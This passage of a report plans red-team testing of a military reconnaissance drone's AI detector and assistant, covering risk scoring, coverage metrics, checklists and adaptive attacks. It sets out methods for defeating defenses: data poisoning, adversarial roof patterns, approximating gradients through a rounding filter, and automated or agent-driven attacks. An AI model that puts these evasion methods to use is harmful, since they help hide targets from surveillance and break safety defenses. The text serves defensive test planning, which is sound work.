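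The curve also pushes the worst risks closer together, even though Muhammad and colleagues want combinations of high likelihood and high impact to stand out. Raising the product of likelihood and impact from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to $U$, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

Muhammad and colleagues account for uncertainty by running simulations in which likelihood and impact vary by up to 10 percent. For training data poisoning, the median score is 0.756, and 90 percent of the results are below 0.771. The spread is narrow because the researchers chose narrow ranges, but the drone's planners could easily be wrong about access to the retraining data by a factor of three.

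CORTEX may be useful to a company that wants to list the risks of its chatbots consistently. For a weapon or a reconnaissance drone, the product of three estimates is easier to check and doesn't depend on how many civilian incidents the press reported.

### Technique maturity as a substitute for likelihood

ATLAS rates maturity as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Cunningham and Dotter write that its maturity filter lets users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". A hurried planner might take a shortcut and turn the three levels into probabilities, such as 0.1 for Feasible, 0.3 for Demonstrated and 0.6 for Realized.

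These numbers would be the same for every system, because a maturity rating doesn't measure whether a particular enemy can reach a particular system. Physical Countermeasures, which MITRE rates Demonstrated, would get 0.3 both for a drone that flies over enemy roads every day and for a camera inside a guarded hangar.

It is an even worse guide to what a state would do in war. An army that develops a reliable roof pattern has good reason not to use it in a border skirmish, because the drone's owners could film it and retrain the detector. It may keep the pattern for the first days of an offensive, when hiding a column from the detector would matter most. Until then, the pattern would have a low maturity rating or none. Writing about secret sources, Brunton and Saunders similarly warn that a lack of intelligence about a planned attack "does not negate the risk".

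CORTEX has the same weakness, since its likelihoods come from public incidents. It assigns a likelihood of zero to the group for displays that make users trust a system too much, although the two recorded incidents in that group prove that the true likelihood is above zero.

Maturity still has some value because an untried method may fail, so commanders may prefer one with a record. The rating is also more informative about the contractor's network than about the battlefield, because criminals and spies constantly attack companies and many of their methods become public. A planner could reasonably raise the estimated chance of success for a technique rated Realized against a similar system, but should base the estimated chance of access on knowledge of the enemy and the drone.

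### Updating the estimates

The Department of Defense requires planners to revise mission-based assessments as they receive test results, operational feedback and new intelligence. For threats, they must refer to the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report or an equivalent. This report is an intelligence product that compares a program's needs with the likely capabilities of its enemies. Each kind of evidence informs a different factor in the formula, so the team should record the three factors separately.

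Intelligence mostly affects access. Suppose the team's 10 percent is the chance that an intruder is already in the contractor's labeling system. Security staff would notice a suspicious login in 30 percent of cases with an intruder, but also in 10 percent of cases without one. If they report such a login, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.3}{0.1\times0.3+0.9\times0.1}=0.25$$

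and the risk from altered retraining data rises from 7 to 17.5. If they report nothing, the estimate falls only to about 8 percent. Silence is weak evidence here because the staff would miss most intruders.

Historical data can correct guesses about how likely an insider is. Bryant starts from a study that found 83 confirmed cases of insiders taking information from the US military and its civilian workforce between 1985 and 2017. He calculates a rate of about one in a million per person, or one in 100,000 if nine out of ten insiders are never caught. For 20 annotators, the higher rate gives a 0.02 percent chance of an insider, a hundredth of the 2 percent assumed in the attack tree. Using it would lower the total chance of access to 7.9 percent and rank extraction first. However, the rate may be too low for a contractor's annotators in wartime, when an enemy would be trying to recruit them.

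Where no data exist, the team has to ask experts. Bryant notes that experts tend to be overconfident and may answer the same question differently on different days. He recommends asking each expert for a range that they believe has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. He cites research showing that, after training, about 85 percent of people can give ranges that contain the true value about 90 percent of the time. For the drone, intelligence officers should estimate access, engineers the chance of success, and commanders the consequence. They should write down their answers before discussing them, so that the others don't simply adopt the most senior person's estimate.

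Planners can also turn expert judgment into a small model. Bryant surveyed cyber test experts about attacks on a component, varying the attacker's goal, the component's robustness and the quality of its engineering. The survey needed 45 questions, down from an impractical 720 in an earlier version. He then fitted a linear formula to the answers. Research he cites found that such formulas often predict better than the experts whose judgments produced them, probably in part because a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

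Test results mostly change the estimate of an attack's chance of success. Suppose the team gives the experts' 20 percent estimate for the patch as much weight as two successes in ten flights. The team then flies 20 passes on which the detector would normally find the carrier, and the patch hides it on nine. The new estimate is (2 + 9) / (10 + 20), or about 37 percent, which raises the patch's risk from 3.6 to 6.6. If the team received the model as a white card, the new estimate applies only to an enemy who also has the model. The flights provide no evidence about how many trucks will carry patches.

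A new estimate can change the test schedule as well as the ranking. The Department of Defense has test organizations use the mission-based assessment to decide when to hold or repeat readiness reviews. If a suspicious login puts the retraining attack far above the others in the ranking, the team could postpone a week of patch flights and check the label archive first.

The team should also keep its old predictions to see whose estimates deserve trust. If it gave 20 attacks a 25 percent chance of success each, about five should succeed. If 12 do, its estimates for untested attacks are probably too low.

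## Measuring coverage, and the charge of checklist testing

When testing of the drone ends, the program manager will want to know how much of the threat the team covered. The easiest answer is the percentage of attacks in the catalog that the team tested. Security companies have advertised such percentages for years, and researchers have checked what they mean.

### What the percentage counts

Technique coverage is the share of applicable catalog techniques that a test campaign has tried:

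$$\text{technique coverage}=\frac{\text{applicable techniques tried}}{\text{all applicable techniques}}$$

If the drone team finds 40 techniques that apply and tries 32 of them, its technique coverage is 80 percent. The figure would be the same whether the drone withstood all 32 attacks or failed every one, because it measures only the share of techniques tried.

The team can also weight each technique by its estimated risk, $r_i$:

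$$\text{risk-weighted coverage}=\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tried}} r_i}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{applicable}} r_i}$$

If the risks of all 40 techniques add up to 100 points and the eight omitted ones account for 65 of them, risk-weighted coverage is only 35 percent. A gap this large is plausible because teams tend to leave out tests that need aircraft, trucks or repeated retraining, and some of the most dangerous attacks on the drone need such tests.

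A program manager who rewards the plain percentage will widen the gap. Suppose each of those eight techniques takes two weeks to test and carries about 8 points, while each of the other 32 takes half a week and carries about 1 point. A team with 20 weeks could spend them in either of these ways:

| Plan | Techniques tried | Technique coverage | Risk-weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 cheap techniques and two expensive ones | 34 | 85% | 51% |
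| All eight expensive techniques and eight cheap ones | 16 | 40% | 74% |

The weighted figure depends on uncertain estimates, so the team should give it as a range. If the eight techniques could account for 40 to 80 points, trying the other 32 covers 20 to 60 percent of the risk.

Both figures also depend on what the team counts in the denominator. If the team decides that six of the eight omitted techniques do not apply, technique coverage rises from 80 to 94 percent without another test. If instead MITRE's next release adds five techniques that apply, coverage falls to 71 percent, although neither the drone nor the testing has changed.

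Measured coverage also depends on how broad the entries are. One flight with a roof pattern can count toward three ATLAS techniques, while one printed sticker is enough to mark all of Physical Countermeasures as tried.

### Combinations of techniques

A count of single techniques does not include combinations. Forty techniques form 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs. A five-step attack chain contains four pairs of successive steps, so ten such chains test at most 40 pairs, or about 2.6 percent of the total.

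That figure makes the testing look worse than it is, because many of the pairs are meaningless. For example, hiding a truck from a detector does not help an attacker search an app store. The team could list only the pairs in which the first step produces something the second step needs, such as copying the model and then designing a pattern on the copy. If 120 pairs qualify, ten well-chosen chains could cover a third of them.

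Even careful testers miss combinations of attack changes. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes NegLS, a defense against model inversion. Earlier researchers had tested NegLS against several modified attacks. Their changes included a different loss function and a higher learning rate, which makes the attacker's search take larger steps. They never combined these two, so they missed a weakness that appeared when an attacker did.

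Testing components one at a time leaves a similar gap. *CrACK* (2026) describes an attack on systems in which several vision models pass information to one another. The attack corrupts what one model passes to the next but leaves the original image, the model files and each model's own output unchanged, so a team that checked each of these separately would miss it. Blurring, compressing or cropping the image cut the success rate of a standard image attack to below 2 percent but had no effect on this one. An attacker would presumably have to get inside the software first, so this threat comes from the intruder rather than the truck crew.

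*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1961 accident in which a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, and the breakup of the aircraft made two more ineffective, leaving only a single switch. Safety engineers who had checked each mechanism alone would not have learned that one accident could defeat three of them.

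### How many attempts a technique needs

On a coverage grid, a cell changes color after one attempt. Suppose an attack works with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest success rate that $n$ failures leave open at 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate the attack could still have |
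|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A single failure is therefore almost no evidence about the technique. Thirty failures are much better evidence, but an enemy whose pattern worked 9.5 percent of the time could send 50 vehicles down the road and expect about five to go undetected. The 9.5 percent limit also applies to only one technique at a time. If all 32 techniques worked 9.5 percent of the time, the team should expect one or two of them to fail in all 30 attempts and look safe.

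The calculation holds only for attacks like those the team tried. Thirty flights with one pattern on one truck in clear weather are evidence about that pattern, truck and weather. *Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient* (2024), from the security company SpecterOps, makes a related point about intrusion-detection rules. If two hacking tools do the same thing and a rule detects only one of them, the rule recognizes that tool rather than the behavior, which can still go undetected. Similarly, a drone detector that resists last year's roof pattern may have learned to recognize only that pattern.

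Language models also need repeated attempts because attack success rates vary from one session to the next and may not be reproducible, as Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*. They suggest taking a benchmark from a series of runs. They also want the attack prompts to fit the application. Prompts about bank transfers would reveal little about an assistant that summarizes vehicle sightings.

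A team that has tried several attacks must also decide how to combine the results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends taking the most effective attack on each image and then averaging over the images. Suppose three roof patterns each hide a truck in 20 of 100 pictures, and no two work on the same picture. The recommended method gives a success rate of 60 percent, while averaging the three patterns' rates gives only 20 percent. The method suits a worst-case laboratory test but overstates what a truck crew could do, since the crew can't change its roof for every frame. For the field, the team could report the most effective pattern for each condition, such as haze or dusk, because a crew could choose its pattern to suit the conditions.

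### Adaptive attacks

More attempts do not help if the attack is wrong for the defense, so testers need adaptive attacks. If the developers change the defense after such a test, the retest is fair only if the attacker can adapt again.

Suppose the contractor adds a filter that rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the picture reaches the detector. A standard attack follows the gradient, but rounding makes most tiny changes to a pixel disappear, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow. The tester records that the attack failed. An attacker who knows about the filter can run the picture through it as usual, but calculate the gradient as if the filter had left the picture unchanged. This gradient is approximate, but often good enough to find a picture that defeats both the filter and the detector.

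*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the first result gradient masking and warns that the harmful inputs still exist even though the standard attack cannot find them. It also considers default settings a poor choice because researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defenses, so there is a good chance they will work badly against a new one.

The best-known demonstration is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 defenses they took from leading machine-learning conferences. They counted a defense as broken if they could substantially lower the accuracy its developers had claimed under attack. They did not try to reduce accuracy to zero, but they reduced most of the defended models' accuracy to that of a baseline model.

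The developers of nearly all 13 defenses had already run adaptive attacks themselves. Almost no developers tested new defenses this way in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But many in effect treated adaptive attacks as a checklist item, reusing one that had defeated some earlier defense without considering how to change it for their own.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked each defense without needing new tools. They read its paper and source code, looked for reasons the original test might have been too weak, and wrote down a hypothesis. They then chose a loss function that would rise only as the attack got stronger, ran a simple search, and revised the attack after each failure. When a defense had many components, they often found that one or two mattered and attacked only those. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own. In 12 of the 13 cases,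 the developers acknowledged that the attack worked, and in the other they did not reply.

Later work on object detectors supports this. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defenses against printed patches and concluded that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass them. Defenses held up relatively well if they used complex or randomized models or relied on properties that all patches share. The tests used pictures of pedestrians, so the results may differ for trucks seen from above.

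Some developers instead offer a mathematical guarantee, which would make counting attempts unnecessary within its limits. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the usual guarantees typically cover only changes too small for a person to notice. A roof pattern is a far larger change. Other guarantees are designed for patches, but Zheng and colleagues note that they assume a fixed size and number of patches, and an enemy has no reason to follow either assumption.

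The 2020 study's further claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks now looks too strong. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that assembles an attack for each defense out of parts of earlier ones. In tests on 24 defenses, it found 3 to 51 percent more adversarial examples than the leading standard tool for ten of them, and did about as well or better on the rest. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025), a language-model agent broke 75 percent of defenses written as exercises but only 13 percent of those from real research. Newer models may do much better.

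A red team with few specialists cannot adapt every attack, so it makes sense to reserve their time for high-risk techniques that the contractor claims to have fixed. A failed standard attack is most misleading in those cases.

### Coverage claims for ATT&CK

Network defenders have used ATT&CK as a scorecard for years. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 57 percent of security professionals used ATT&CK to evaluate the products they had installed. The paper also reports that at least 19 vendors mentioned ATT&CK in their advertising.

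The researchers examined products that watch computers for signs of an attack. These products rely largely on rules that each describe a suspicious action, and vendors label most rules with ATT&CK techniques. A product "covers" a technique if at least one of its rules is labeled with that technique. The data come from October 2022, when the catalog's section for business networks had 191 techniques.

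| Product | Labeled rules | Techniques covered | Techniques covered by high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |

Coverage fell by roughly half for the two products with risk scores when the researchers counted only the rules that the vendors rate as high-risk. Analysts are less likely to act on the lower-rated rules, some of which set off many false alarms. A collection of 2,195 rules written by volunteers reached 79 percent coverage, which also fell when the researchers removed the less critical rules.

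None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, often for good reasons. The known ways of detecting 21 of these work poorly, and another 13 target systems that software on an ordinary computer cannot observe. A vendor that sought full coverage would have to add rules that produce mostly noise. Similarly, testers in a drone program that demanded full coverage would have to stage attacks that hardly make sense for a drone.

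The labels were inconsistent across products. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware or hacking group, for which at least two of the products had rules. For 19 of them, no two products agreed on a single technique. In one case, two products had almost identical rules for the same suspicious use of a network utility, but one labeled it as a way of controlling an infected computer and the other as a way of stealing data. Both labels are reasonable, so two vendors that detect the same behavior can end up with different scores.

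Customers may take the scores more literally than the experts do. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that some of its clients read 90 percent coverage as "90% secure". MITRE staff said the most common misconception they saw was that ATT&CK lists every attack. In its guidelines, MITRE warns users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique, and not to assume that detecting one way of carrying it out is enough.

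More recently, MITRE has proposed a better measure. Antonia Feffer's *Beyond the Heatmap* (2026) divides each technique into implementations, or distinct ways of carrying it out. For example, an intruder can schedule a task on a Windows computer from the command line or by editing the system's settings database directly. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, the defender reports 2/8 instead of coloring the cell green. MITRE also scores how easily an attacker could avoid a rule and how well the rule separates attacks from normal activity. In a case study, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense applied the method to the behavior of the hacking group Volt Typhoon and concluded that high technique coverage can hide both undetected implementations and weak rules.

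All this evidence is about which rules defenders have, but counting the attacks a red team has tried poses the same problem, and the drone team can use the same solution. It might divide Physical Countermeasures into roof patterns, strips on the ground, heated panels, radar reflectors, disguises, decoys, lasers and lamps. A team that has tested only roof patterns and decoys would report 2/8. Even 8/8 would not mean that the team had tried everything, because the list includes only implementations that somebody has thought of.

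### Security theater, and what checklists are good for

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha and colleagues surveyed published exercises and research, and found that AI red-teaming varies widely in its purpose, setting and the decisions it informs, and that the purpose is often vague. (Michael Feffer is not the Feffer who works at MITRE.) They consider red-teaming valuable, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theater, meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

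A catalog could make testing done for show more convincing, because a colored grid looks like a measurement. It can also discourage testers from investigating problems they notice. If the contract pays for 40 completed techniques, a tester who sees that the detector struggles near water has a reason to ignore the problem and move on to the next entry. A clever opponent can also read ATLAS and may prefer attacks that are missing from it, assuming that the drone's testers worked through the list.

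There is still a good case for checklists. A list of required attacks helps inexperienced testers and sets a minimum that a hurried contractor can't quietly skip.

A fixed list of attacks also lets testers compare defenses. Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier researchers had tested patch defenses with different attacks, settings and patch positions, so nobody could tell which defense was better. They ran the same 94 kinds of patch against every defense. Without a defense, the detectors' average precision under attack was about 31 on a scale of 100. The two best defenses, NutNet and PAD, raised it to about 76. NutNet's lowest score on any detector was 56, compared with 41 for PAD. PAD also needed about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a drone. A program choosing between two contractors would want this information, but it would then have to run adaptive attacks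 on the winner.

The best evidence that checklists prevent omissions comes from medicine. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied eight hospitals before and after they introduced a surgical checklist. Staff completed all six of the tracked safety steps for about a third of patients before the change and more than half after it, and the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) found no significant drop in deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted surgical checklists, so the benefit may depend on how people use the list.

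Surgery also differs from red-teaming in that the steps that prevent an infection are much the same for every patient, while an attacker can study a checklist and try something it doesn't cover. A checklist should therefore help a red team with routine work, such as confirming that the drone rejects an unsigned model file, but it is much less likely to help the team find an attack that nobody has described.

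### Catalog-first, objective-first and mixed campaigns

In a catalog-first campaign, the team works through the applicable techniques in the catalog. In an objective-first campaign, the team starts from something the enemy wants, such as getting a missile carrier to its firing position unreported, and uses whatever works.

An objective-first team might discover without using a catalog that a truck parked under a tree goes undetected, or that the assistant cancels repeat flights too readily. But it is also likely to stop too early. Once the team has hidden the truck under a tree, it has achieved its objective and has little reason to spend three weeks poisoning the training data. The program manager can prevent this by barring the team from reusing each successful method and sending it back to find another.

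Some catalogs try to combine the two approaches. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) groups 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques under 19 attacker objectives. A company worried about tampering with messages between its AI agents can pick that objective and test the techniques listed under it. This helps with choosing tests, but the objectives are still a fixed list written for commercial software. The report also lists each technique under one objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that techniques often serve several.

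Their comparison with other catalogs warrants some caution. They give their own framework full marks in all seven categories and rate ATLAS "No" for coverage of agents and tools, although MITRE had added its first large set of agent techniques to ATLAS three months earlier.

Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argue for combining three approaches, which start from attackers' techniques (as ATLAS does), the security functions an organization has to perform, and the stages of a system's development. Used alone, a list of attacks covers only threats from adversaries, a list of functions makes it hard to judge which threats are covered, and a list of stages can omit work that belongs to no single stage. When the researchers applied the function and stage approaches to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023, they found gaps in pre-release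 reviews and post-release monitoring. Their paper offers reasoning and examples but reports no measurements of how many weaknesses each approach finds.

The 13 broken defenses are indirect evidence for planning tests around the target. The developers reused known attacks and found few weaknesses, while outside researchers designed attacks for each defense and broke all 13. But those researchers were among the most experienced in the field and had no stake in the defenses, so their skill and independence may explain as much of the difference as their method does.

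A drone program could measure the difference on its own system. Two teams of similar skill would test the same drone for the same number of weeks, one from the catalog and one from objectives, without sharing results. Suppose the catalog team finds 12 weaknesses, the objective team finds 10, and four are the same. Together they have found 18. If the two searches were independent, the overlap would also give an estimate of the total:

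$$\frac{12\times10}{4}=30$$

The estimate suggests that about 12 weaknesses remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Here it probably gives too low a number, because both teams will tend to find the easy weaknesses, which increases the overlap. The estimate is also very rough because the counts are so small. If the teams had shared three weaknesses instead of four, the estimated total would be 40.

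Most programs can't afford two full teams, and for them a mixed campaign seems best. With 20 tester-weeks, the drone team could spend 12 on two or three objectives, then four on a quick pass through the catalog to see what it had overlooked. The last four would go to high-risk techniques that still needed work and to retesting the contractor's repairs. Inexperienced testers may waste some of the early weeks if the objectives come first, but testers who have just read 40 technique descriptions will probably find it harder to think of new ones.

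### What a coverage report should state

A report on the whole campaign needs more than a percentage, but it can still fit on a page or two. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|
| Catalog and release | ATLAS, July 2026, with three attacks that the team added |
| Applicable techniques | 40, with a list of those excluded and the reason for each |
| Techniques tried | 32 of 40 (80%) |
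| Share of estimated risk | 35%, with a range of 20 to 60% |
| Results | 9 techniques worked at least once, 23 did not |
| Implementations | Physical Countermeasures: 2 of 8 |
| Attempts | Roof patterns: 30 passes on which the detector would normally find the truck, all detected, so the true success rate could be up to 9.5% |
| Attacker's knowledge | Model file supplied as a white card for 11 techniques |
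| Adaptive work | 15 days on the patch alarm; standard attacks only against the other defenses |
| Combinations | 10 chains, which cover 40 of the 120 meaningful pairs |
| Attacks outside the catalog | 6 tried, 2 worked |
| Versions | September detector; assistant last changed in August |

The row on adaptive work should list each defense the team faced and whether the testers knew how it worked. Otherwise, a reader can't tell a strong defense from a weak attack. The row on attempts should include every technique that failed, since a failure after one try means something very different from a failure after 300.

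The excluded techniques need an independent check, because a team can raise its coverage score by excluding a technique instead of testing it. Someone outside the team could review ten exclusions chosen at random. The program should also avoid comparing its percentage with another program's unless both used the same catalog release, the same rules for which techniques apply and the same definition of "tried".

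Officials who have to approve the drone will probably read only the first paragraph, so it should name the untested attacks that matter most. "We did not test poisoned training footage or heated panels" is more useful to them than "80 percent". They can then order the missing tests, restrict where the drone flies, or accept the risk knowing what it is.
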